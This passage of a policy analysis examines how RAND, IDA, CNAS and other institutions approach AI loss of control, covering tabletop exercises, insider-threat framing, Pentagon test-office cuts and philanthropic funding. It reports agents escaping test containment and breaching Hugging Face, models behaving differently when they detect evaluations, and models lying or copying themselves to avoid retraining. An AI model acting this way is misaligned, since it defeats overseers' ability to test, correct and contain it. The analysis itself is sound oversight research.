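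Another difficulty is that the levels rise mainly with how often and where a behavior appears, and much less with how capable the model is. A laboratory could find that an extremely powerful model schemes against its developers, and the level could still be 1 or 2. This works if loss of control comes gradually, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect. But if a single highly capable system escaped, the world could go from level 1 directly to level 5. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma uses a different test to separate level 3 from level 4: whether people can still reverse what is happening. That is closer to what an official needs to know, but harder to judge than a count of incidents.

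CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* opens with a series of disclosures from summer 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each reported that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to the summary in CNAS's *Featured Reports*. On IST's scale, these incidents would be level 1 because they happened during tests, or level 2 because several findings point the same way. Neither level fits well, because a test is no longer controlled if the agent can leave it.

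Irreversible loss of control, the subject of CNAS's subtitle, *The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, matters more than any single escape. After leaving a test environment, an agent would still need computers that its developer can't switch off, a way to keep paying for them, and enough skill to avoid discovery. Security agencies have experience tracing servers and payments, so on this view they have a role even after a model escapes. Apollo's memo deals mainly with the period before an escape, and IST's levels deal mainly with when to raise the alarm.

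### What an insider program can and cannot do

Of these framings, insider risk is the easiest for an agency to put into practice. It also fits the fact that firewalls do little against someone who already has a password. An agency that thinks of a model as an insider will ask which files the model needs and who approved its permissions, and will keep checking after buying it. CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) notes that monitoring and access control are old concerns in software security, but that agents bring new problems too.

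In some ways a model is easier to supervise than a person. An agency can record every instruction the model receives and every command it runs. Before giving the model real access, the agency can also test it in thousands of fictional scenarios that give it a chance to misbehave, which is more testing than any employee would tolerate.

But investigators vet people by looking at their history, including debts, foreign contacts and criminal records, and a model has none of these. An agency has to test the model instead, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list evidence that models can change their behavior when they detect an evaluation. A new version of the model can also behave differently from the one that passed, so an agency would have to repeat the tests at every update.

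Copies are a bigger problem. One clerk's disloyalty is little evidence that another clerk in the same office is disloyal. But ten thousand copies of a model share the same weights, so a flaw from training is present in all of them and may appear in many places at once. A second copy is also a poor check on the first, which weakens the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. An agency can dismiss a disloyal clerk and carry on, but it may have to withdraw every copy of a disloyal model, which gives managers who depend on the model a strong reason to call the incident a glitch.

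Insider-threat programs are also designed for threats that move at human speed. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official and one of the memo's examples, passed secrets to Moscow over two decades. An AI agent with the same access could copy the files in minutes, before any supervisor had read an alert. Controls therefore have to block actions automatically, because a program built around reports and interviews would mostly be useful for explaining the damage afterwards.

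An agency also cannot deter a model the way it deters a person. Most employees who are tempted to steal secrets know that they could go to prison, but a model has no career or freedom to lose. The closest thing to a punishment is retraining or replacement. In some laboratory tests, models have lied or copied themselves to avoid these outcomes, so the threat could give a model with such tendencies a reason to hide its misconduct.

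The analogy also defines misalignment from the employer's point of view. Pistillo and colleagues count whistleblowing as a misaligned action because the organization did not want it. That rule is reasonable for a model with access to classified files, since a mistaken accusation could expose real secrets. But under the same rule, a perfectly loyal model would also help an official who was breaking the law, and an insider-threat program would not flag it.

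Finally, people can lose control without any betrayal. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish between losing control *of* an AI system that breaks through its restrictions and losing control *to* AI by gradually handing over decisions until people can't take them back. An insider program looks for unauthorized acts, so it would miss a case in which commanders, with proper approval at every step, came to rely on a model for choosing targets and no longer had the staff to check its choices.

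## Crisis exercises about AGI

RAND's AGI exercises are tabletop exercises in which participants play officials responding to a fictional crisis while a facilitator leads the discussion. They make people decide what to do, whereas an official can read about misaligned AI and agree that it is dangerous without ever deciding how to respond if a model escaped. RAND has now run hundreds of sessions. According to its researcher Rich Girven, the first 52, completed by October 2025, used nine scenarios and totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour session.

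### The Day After method

In 1995, the Defense Department wanted an exercise about attacks on computer networks, and RAND used the Day After method, which it had already used to study nuclear proliferation. The scenario, set around 2000, was a conflict that pitted Iran against the United States and its allies, with Saudi Arabia under threat. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months and revised it along the way, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*.

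The AGI version needs no preparation, so busy people can attend and RAND can repeat it with many different groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes sessions with 10 to 16 participants. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the national security advisor.

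In the first turn, an expert briefs the participants on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Politics and technology are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. The participants ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually worsens, and they reconsider their recommendation. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

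A note-taker records the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write a report with three lists: the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that somebody should write in advance.

Smith and colleagues justify the method by arguing that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to manage mainly through early policymaking. They expect policy to develop through crises and incidents instead, so they want officials to prepare for those. This is a plausible view of how Washington works, but it means participants spend most of their time on what to do after something has gone wrong.

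### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a major cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants consider shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

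In every run, they argued about who had done it and whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended almost entirely on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
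| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

A president could not safely combine these responses, because a government mobilizing against China around Taiwan can hardly ask Beijing to coordinate an emergency shutdown of computer networks. But participants identified some steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, including stronger defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of suspect data centers, and plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

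The second turn is set a week later. Participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also wanted China's help and thought it would be useful to have a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before any such crisis. One group realized that the agents had probably compromised the communications this cooperation would need.

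In two of the runs, some participants thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response. At least some participants in every run wanted a plan to continue AI development during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

The capabilities in the resulting report include targeted shutdowns, rapid analysis of AI models, secure communications, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. None concerns how a company should train or test a model before releasing it. The exercise gave loss of control unusual prominence for a national security discussion, but it left out most of what AI safety researchers would want to know about the causes. The participants came closest to addressing these causes when they asked for a better understanding of a rogue agent's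 "motivations and psychology" so that they could communicate with it.

### Two Moonshots: outpace China or reach an understanding?

Unlike Robot Insurgency, which starts with an unknown attacker, Two Moonshots starts with a race. American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

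*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario. Participants had to judge whether either technical claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. They also discussed what was holding American companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

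Participants disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, for the sake of long-term human security.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. This fits Root's model, in which a decisive weapon makes the race worse.

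The two scenarios suggest, worryingly, that governments may be reluctant to cooperate until AI has caused a disaster. All the groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China after AI agents had caused a disaster, while participants in Two Moonshots, where there was still time to prevent one, were divided. The groups and scenarios differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Pandemics, lost jobs and a European crisis

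RAND ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create. The virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. According to Shenk and colleagues, participants debated whether AI made biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or changed the threat completely. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

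Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is sensible advice, since surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak, but an official could follow it without forming any opinion about AI.

The largest set of results so far is about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) combines results from 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The two scenarios were "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", and the players came from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could handle. Both scenarios began with severe disruption, so these warnings are evidence that players thought the safety nets were weak, but little evidence of how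 many jobs AI will eliminate.

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used observations from five exercises to ask what people outside government could do. They suggest that developers document safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Large customers, investors and insurers could then reward companies that manage risk well, and employers and unions could plan for workers who need new jobs. Much of this would happen before a crisis. People playing cabinet members mostly thought of shutdowns, deterrence and intelligence, so the choice of roles probably shapes the recommendations as much as the scenario does. But Cibralic and colleagues also used interviews and published research, so not all of their ideas came from players.

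RAND Europe has used the same method with a scenario that doesn't involve a race between America and China. Working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, it ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for cyberattacks on a massive scale, and the participants' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor's equally capable model appeared. It had few safeguards and was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download it, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

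*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials found it hard to act against a company their government had supported, because doing so meant admitting a failure. They also could not independently check what the developer told them about its model. They spent time arguing about whether the attacks counted as a national crisis, so they recommended agreeing on thresholds in advance. This scenario is much less dramatic than Robot Insurgency, but officials may find it more useful because it involves decisions they could face with existing technology.

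### Intelligence Rising

Academic researchers built an exercise about advanced AI years before RAND's series. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a role-play with no fixed structure and kept that form until mid-2019. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) traced the approach to Prussian wargames of the late 18th century and found that nobody had yet used role-play to study the future of AI.

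In the later version of Intelligence Rising, four teams representing governments and AI companies compete and bargain as AI advances, and each team's decisions change the situation for the others. RAND, by contrast, writes the second turn of a Day After exercise before the participants have made any decisions, so a Robot Insurgency group that recommended shutting down every network in the first turn would still find AI agents everywhere in the second. RAND's format is therefore good at showing what people want to do, but it cannot show whether their choices would have worked. Intelligence Rising does show consequences, though they depend on the rules and on the judgment of the people running the game.

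*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games. Races between teams tended to make the situation less stable. Teams made international agreements, but these often came under strain. The evidence came from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators, who had seen far more games than any participant but were judging their own exercise.

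The game's designers wanted to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The second aim makes the game partly an attempt at persuasion. RAND says its exercises are meant to find out what the government lacks, but participants also spend two hours acting as though an AI catastrophe were happening.

### What an exercise can show

One good discussion is enough to establish some findings from an exercise. If a group notices that the best response to a Chinese attack would ruin the best response to a rogue AI, anyone can check the reasoning, so it does not matter how many groups noticed it or whether the participants were typical. One discussion can also reveal practical gaps. If officials cannot say who would order a data center to disconnect, the government has a problem even if the scenario never happens.

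Claims about what officials in general would do are much weaker. Of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations and 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of the officials were in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. When Smith and colleagues report that participants in "all exercises" wanted something, they are partly reporting what think-tank researchers imagine a cabinet secretary would want.

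RAND also looked for officials whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, and then asked for recommendations. It made sense to invite these people because they might well handle a real AI crisis. But the method probably left out many officials who think AGI is a distraction, and their objections would be useful.

The scenario limits the conclusions further. Smith and colleagues state that they chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control" because of its potential size, although it is unclear how it might come about. A participant who doubts that AI agents could take over factories has to accept that premise by the second turn. The results therefore provide no evidence about how likely such an event is, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that they do.

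RAND's staff also took part in almost every stage. They wrote the scenario, chose the participants and decided from the notes which issues were most important, and two colleagues reviewed the report. Gifts from AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the work. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but they would be more convincing if a second team, working independently from the same notes, reached them too.

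RAND currently has a long list of things that participants said they wanted, without having to give anything up for them. Its plans for later runs could improve this evidence. Smith and colleagues suggest giving some participants a new capability, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly, and observing whether it helps. If RAND compared enough groups with and without such a capability, it could learn which investments change decisions.

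### Do participants change their minds?

Exercise organizers often hope to change how participants think, and there is some old evidence that this happens. RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* reports that players in the 1990s exercise on information warfare took the threat much more seriously the more they learned and debated. But this was the organizers' own observation. It doesn't show whether spending several hours on any new subject would have had the same effect, or whether the change lasted a year.

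Evidence on the AI exercises is thinner. The Robot Insurgency report describes no survey of participants' beliefs before and after the exercise. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues wrote that an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's participants was still forthcoming. Officials may well have left these exercises with new opinions, contacts or plans, but no published measurement shows a lasting change.

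Such a study would not have to be large. RAND could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to an exercise and the other half to a two-hour briefing on the same subject, and question everyone before, immediately after and six months later. With 119 participants, the number who took part in Viral Uplift, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, though somewhat less in practice because people in the same session influence one another. Persuading senior officials to answer a questionnaire six months later would probably be harder than meeting the statistical requirements.

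A lasting change in belief would not necessarily be an improvement. Sean Lawson, who writes about the politics of cybersecurity, gives two examples from the history of the phrase "the day after". The first is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which President Reagan wrote in his diary had helped change his views on such a war. The second is RAND's cyberspace exercises of the 1990s, including one in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), written when the United States was at war with Iran, observed that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective Iranian response. The scenario was never meant as a forecast, so one war doesn't refute it, but the war shows how a vivid story can make the wrong danger seem most urgent.

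### Exercises as persuasion and the idea of a race

Lawson mainly criticizes the AI industry. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that companies were preparing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, and were hurrying to educate members of Congress about it. Lawson argues that such exercises follow a familiar script from cybersecurity policy, in which disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it first. Lawson adds that journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

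Parts of the script also appear in RAND's work, although RAND has no AI product to sell and Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile. Smith and colleagues assume that policy will mostly follow crises, and some of their participants worried about public panic before they knew who had attacked. Exercises that begin with a disaster also give participants little reason to ask whether the disaster was likely.

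A more specific concern is that exercises teach officials to see AI as a race with China. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a tabletop exercise for members of two House committees. *Red Kraken*, CSIS's account of the exercise, opens with two events from that month. OpenAI revealed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community, to complete their task. A day later, China's leader, Xi Jinping, presented Beijing as the head of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken* treats both events as signs of a new age of cyber strategy in which China is trying to dominate the United States in an AI race, although the first was a containment failure at an American company. This framing could easily leave members of Congress thinking about China rather than about how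 the models escaped.

RAND's own exercises partly support this concern. Two Moonshots starts from the race, and many of the ideas participants discussed would speed up American AI. Participants could draw almost the opposite lesson from Robot Insurgency, because a president who blamed China too quickly might start a war with the country whose help was most needed. The European exercises did not include a race, so the Day After method does not require one.

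In both of RAND's scenarios about China, everyone plays an American official, so nobody has to explain how the same events look to China's leaders. Those leaders might think an unexplained worldwide cyberattack was American, or see an American company's request for government support as a military program. RAND could test how much this matters by running Two Moonshots with some groups playing China's leaders, who learn that the United States has announced the $200 billion project. If those groups wanted to race for the same reasons as the American ones, participants on both sides would better understand what their own policy might provoke.

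## IDA and dependence on government sponsors

RAND could run hundreds of AGI exercises without waiting for an agency to ask, because gifts helped pay for them. IDA gets almost all its revenue from defense work, and its AI research mostly deals with problems that Pentagon offices already have. IDA's *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's work as helping the government "secure AI dominance". IDA tests AI systems, attacks them to find weaknesses, advises agencies on AI strategy and builds AI tools for government research, but its list of subjects does not include loss of control.

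One of IDA's main customers has been the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created this office in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons perform in realistic conditions. No major weapon can go into full production without its approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

### What IDA means by a trustworthy system

Testers can't try a weapon in every situation, so they test it in some and infer how it will perform in the rest. AI makes such inferences much less reliable. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, give two reasons: nobody can fully predict an AI system's outputs, and tiny changes in its inputs, sometimes too small to detect, can alter those outputs.

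In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) proposed that IDA's audience of military testers ask which decisions a system makes within a particular task, which avoids the argument about what counts as real AI.

| Kind of autonomy | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Setting a goal or a limit | Deciding to turn left at the next street |
| Perceptual | Judging the current situation | Deciding whether a person is looking at the machine |
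| Procedural | Choosing the next action | An autopilot keeping a plane at its altitude |

By this definition even a landmine has some autonomy, because it decides whether something is a target. Testers know exactly what sets off a simple pressure mine, so they can predict how it will behave in untested conditions. A mine that combines several sensors makes the same decision, but testers need many more trials if they can't see how it decides.

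Porter and colleagues therefore want the Pentagon to buy the rights to inspect decision software, since companies' claims of ownership had already kept testers from seeing how several systems worked. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, they recommend something like the training of a medical resident. The military would first field only the least risky capability, under supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with riskier ones. If those choices were good, the military would give the system more freedom.

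A year later, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) gave IDA's sponsor a three-part definition of trustworthiness. When used correctly, the system must dependably do its job well and avoid doing undesirable things. The people who work with it must also dependably use it correctly. Tate added this last condition because a good machine can still produce bad results. In experiments, some AI tools for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers, but in ordinary clinics they raised costs without improving detection.

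Tate recommends writing an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, based on test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The official who authorizes that use decides how much confidence is enough.

Safety here means reliable performance in a defined job, which is a different concern from loss of control. Porter and colleagues expected people to keep setting the higher-level goals for the foreseeable future. That was reasonable for the weapons of 2020, but it largely left out the possibility of misalignment. Tate's definition could cover misalignment, since a model that secretly copies itself is doing something undesirable. But a tester would still need to distinguish a reliable model from one that behaves well because it has recognized the test.

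The two concerns overlap more in their methods. Porter and colleagues argue that testers must understand how a system makes decisions before they can be confident about its performance, and interpretability researchers make a similar argument about frontier models. Giving a system more freedom only as trust in it grows would be a sensible precaution with a model that might be misaligned.

### The 2025 cuts and what followed

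On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. CBS News put the previous civilian staff at 118, while a defense official told DefenseScoop it was 82. A later federal audit found 126 authorized posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

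Hegseth also ended all contractor support within a week, and the office's director would have to wait 60 days before asking for more. The office had spent much of its money on contracts with IDA, MITRE, a commercial contractor and universities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

The following Monday, IDA received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. IDA's president, retired general Norton Schwartz, wrote to staff that the institute had considered this an "unlikely event" and could no longer afford its current workforce. When CBS News asked that week, IDA had decided to cut jobs but had not yet dismissed anyone.

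Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year from an office that cost about $377 million, and called some of its work redundant and nonessential. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026), meaning that late weapons also endanger troops. These reasons concern cost and speed, and nothing in them suggests that he was punishing IDA for something it had found.

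The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The number of weapons programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had canceled them. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. GAO did not identify a case of this happening.

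Military Times reported that the cuts also eliminated a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Its staff were presumably among the more likely people in the office to consider an unfamiliar question about AI.

The Pentagon also depended on IDA. IDA managed the office's raw test data, and when its contract stopped, the remaining officials lost access to the data for about two months. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository. Doing so would make IDA easier to replace if its contract stopped again.

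Both Republicans and Democrats had doubts about the cuts. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they would amount to reversing congressional policy. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress then required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office's duties and for support from FFRDCs. In an August 2026 letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross argued that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting these requirements.

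IDA's Operational Evaluation Division survived, and it got a new director in April 2026, according to IDA's *Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division* (2026). IDA also still has a general Pentagon contract worth up to $1.4 billion that runs until June 2029, according to GovCon Wire's *IDA Books $1.4B DOD Research and Test Support Services Contract*.

### Cuts at RAND and MITRE

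RAND laid off more than 11 percent of its staff on October 21, 2025, or about 260 people if it was still as large as in 2023. A spokesman said only that RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier, according to *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, Briefly's digest of a newspaper report. Casuso (2025) reported in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* that 73 of some 800 employees at the Santa Monica headquarters lost their jobs.

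RAND did not give federal cuts as the reason, though they are an obvious possible cause because agencies provide most of its revenue. Gifts to RAND had nearly tripled in fiscal 2025, but evidently did not make up for whatever else had changed.

The cause is somewhat clearer at MITRE. In April 2025 it announced 442 layoffs in Virginia, after the administration said it was canceling more than $28 million in MITRE contracts, according to JoJack (2025). But those contracts were worth less than 2 percent of MITRE's annual revenue, so losing them may not explain all the layoffs.

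The same month, MITRE nearly lost the contract for CVE, its public list of software vulnerabilities. The list gives each known flaw a number so that security teams can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE had run the list since 1999, and nobody seriously doubted that it was useful. On April 15, MITRE warned that funding would run out the next day, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract just in time.

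### Who chooses the questions and releases the answers

Tate's work on trust was written for the Pentagon's assistant director for autonomy, as part of a project on testing autonomous systems. An IDA analyst who wanted to study whether a model might resist being shut down would usually first have to find an official willing to pay for the study. IDA's researchers do seem to have some room for projects of their own, since Porter and colleagues worked on a task for a cross-divisional group on statistics and data science. But Porter's team still chose a problem that military testers already had.

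A sponsor can also influence who sees the results. In September 2025 two MITRE researchers presented a method for finding hazards in a system built on a language model. The marking on their slides, *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), lists the Pentagon's developmental test office as the controller and includes the number of the case in which the Pentagon cleared them for release. The Pentagon allowed unlimited distribution of these slides, but outsiders cannot count the studies that never get such clearance. IDA may well have written about loss of control for a sponsor that kept the work private.

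A sponsor can quickly make public work harder to find, as the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) did with its annual reports. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all the unclassified ones from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. It had still produced its *2025 Annual Report* after the cuts. Many of the documents remained online for anyone who knew the exact address, and POGO, a watchdog group, collected links to them. Warren and Norcross could not determine the Pentagon's justification. Their letter also cites a 2021 news report that the office planned to restrict information on weapons programs, so the trend toward secrecy began before Hegseth.

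### Do long-term agreements and peer review protect candor?

FFRDC agreements are supposed to make frank advice possible. A center with a five-year agreement does not have to win each customer again every few months, so its analysts can deliver bad news more safely. Peer review adds some protection, because a sponsor who dislikes a conclusion can't easily dismiss it as one analyst's opinion. Eight people reviewed Porter and colleagues' paper, two of them from outside IDA.

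IDA's publications include some frank criticism. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's AI center asked weapons programs whether they used AI, none replied, although the center had itself counted several hundred that did. Tate warns that the Pentagon must either field systems of unknown trustworthiness or accept limits on what it can do with them. The Pentagon allowed IDA to publish both, though neither would please an official who wanted to field AI quickly.

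The events of 2025 exposed a weakness in the agreements. They make a center eligible to receive work, but the money comes from separate tasks, which an office can stop in a week. IDA could therefore keep its FFRDC status and its $1.4 billion contract while losing all its work for one of its main customers. Peer review didn't protect IDA either, because nobody had claimed that its analysis was wrong.

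Congress designed the customer, DOT&E, to be independent, but that did not help either. The office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, and its duties are written into law. If one memo could remove most of its staff, a research center that depends on the office's contracts has good reason to be careful.

An analyst who has watched colleagues lose their jobs might avoid an unwelcome subject, but no published evidence shows that this happened at IDA. The layoffs at RAND are weak evidence about candor because RAND never explained them, and the near-loss of the CVE contract shows only that useful work can lose its funding.

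Having several sponsors gives a center some protection. According to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Institute for Defense Analyses*, IDA also supports the developmental test office. MITRE was still working on language models for that office months after the cuts. But these offices answer to the same secretary, so they offer little protection when the secretary's priorities change.

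An FFRDC can give an agency an unwelcome answer to a question the agency asked, such as that its tests are poor, but it can seldom keep pressing a concern that no sponsor wants to study. An independent think tank doesn't need a sponsor's agreement to study a topic. CNAS's *Off Target*, published in March 2026, treated AI alignment as a national security problem. Gifts can give RAND similar freedom. However, IDA has access to test data that CNAS would find very hard to get.

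An IDA analyst who worries about misalignment would therefore do best to propose a question that a test office already has reason to ask, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. If it does, the office's test results are unreliable, which matters to its officials even if they aren't worried about loss of control.

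## Philanthropic funding of RAND and the charge of undue influence

RAND, unlike IDA, can use gifts to study a danger that no official has asked about, but the gifts also raise the suspicion that donors have bought influence over its advice to the government. Most of the suspicion concerns Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

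Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some have joined the companies building it in the hope of making it safer. Some critics of the gifts therefore think RAND's work helps a movement that wants to slow AI down, while others think it helps the leading AI companies.

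### What Open Philanthropy gave

An early gift, unrelated to AI, helped fund a RAND report on how Vermont might legalize cannabis. State law required a report of some kind, but officials had found only $20,000 for it, and RAND's lead researcher thought a useful one would cost at least $123,000. RAND asked for help in 2014, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied the other $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the decision at length and describes doubts about it, including whether a cheaper researcher would have done nearly as well.

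The gifts for AI have been much larger, with much shorter published explanations. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* has three short paragraphs on a gift more than fifty times the size of the Vermont one. The table lists that gift and six others from the two funders' pages.

| Date | Amount | What RAND used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund |
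| May 2023 | $16.5 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; RAND's graduate school; a China research center; research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

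These gifts total $48.5 million. Open Philanthropy classifies $32 million as work on the risks of advanced AI and the rest as biosecurity.

Press reports and politicians have given lower totals, partly because they counted different gifts. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an October report for Politico, put the year's gifts at more than $15 million, counting the $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on AI. He had added the $5.5 million to the $10.5 million from October and left out biosecurity, so the two totals, though similar, have only the $5.5 million gift in common.

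The biosecurity gift has also grown. Open Philanthropy listed it at $14 million in May 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* now lists $16.5 million, with the same date and almost the same wording. The funder presumably added money to the original gift. The three gifts dated 2023 are now listed at a total of $32.5 million, about twice what either Politico or Cruz reported.

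### Money at the president's discretion

Open Philanthropy gave all seven gifts for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to divide among projects at his discretion. This gives RAND real protection from donor influence, because Open Philanthropy has less ground to complain about a study than a donor who ordered it. In October 2023, some of the money went to a research center on China, which a donor worried about AI might not have chosen to fund.

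But the funder knew it was paying for Matheny's judgment. On its web page, Good Ventures praises his earlier work at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, at Georgetown's CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy made seven gifts in a little over two years, so it could see how Matheny had spent one before deciding on the next, and it did not need to write conditions into any of them. The arrangement gives Matheny unusual power inside RAND, since colleagues who want the money have to persuade him, as president, instead of an outside client.

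RAND also has donors other than Open Philanthropy. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a group of donors who jointly fund large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary. Canary is a joint project in which RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop ways to detect dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, which leaves up to $21 million for RAND, more than any single gift in the table. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $1 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

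Even if all the 2024 and 2025 gifts in the table fell into fiscal 2025, they would make up only about 3 percent of RAND's revenue for that year and a sixth of its contributions. RAND could survive without Open Philanthropy's support, but its work on AGI relies heavily on gifts and would be much harder to sustain. These gifts can therefore fund much of what officials hear from RAND about AGI.

### Matheny, Anthropic and the Horizon fellows

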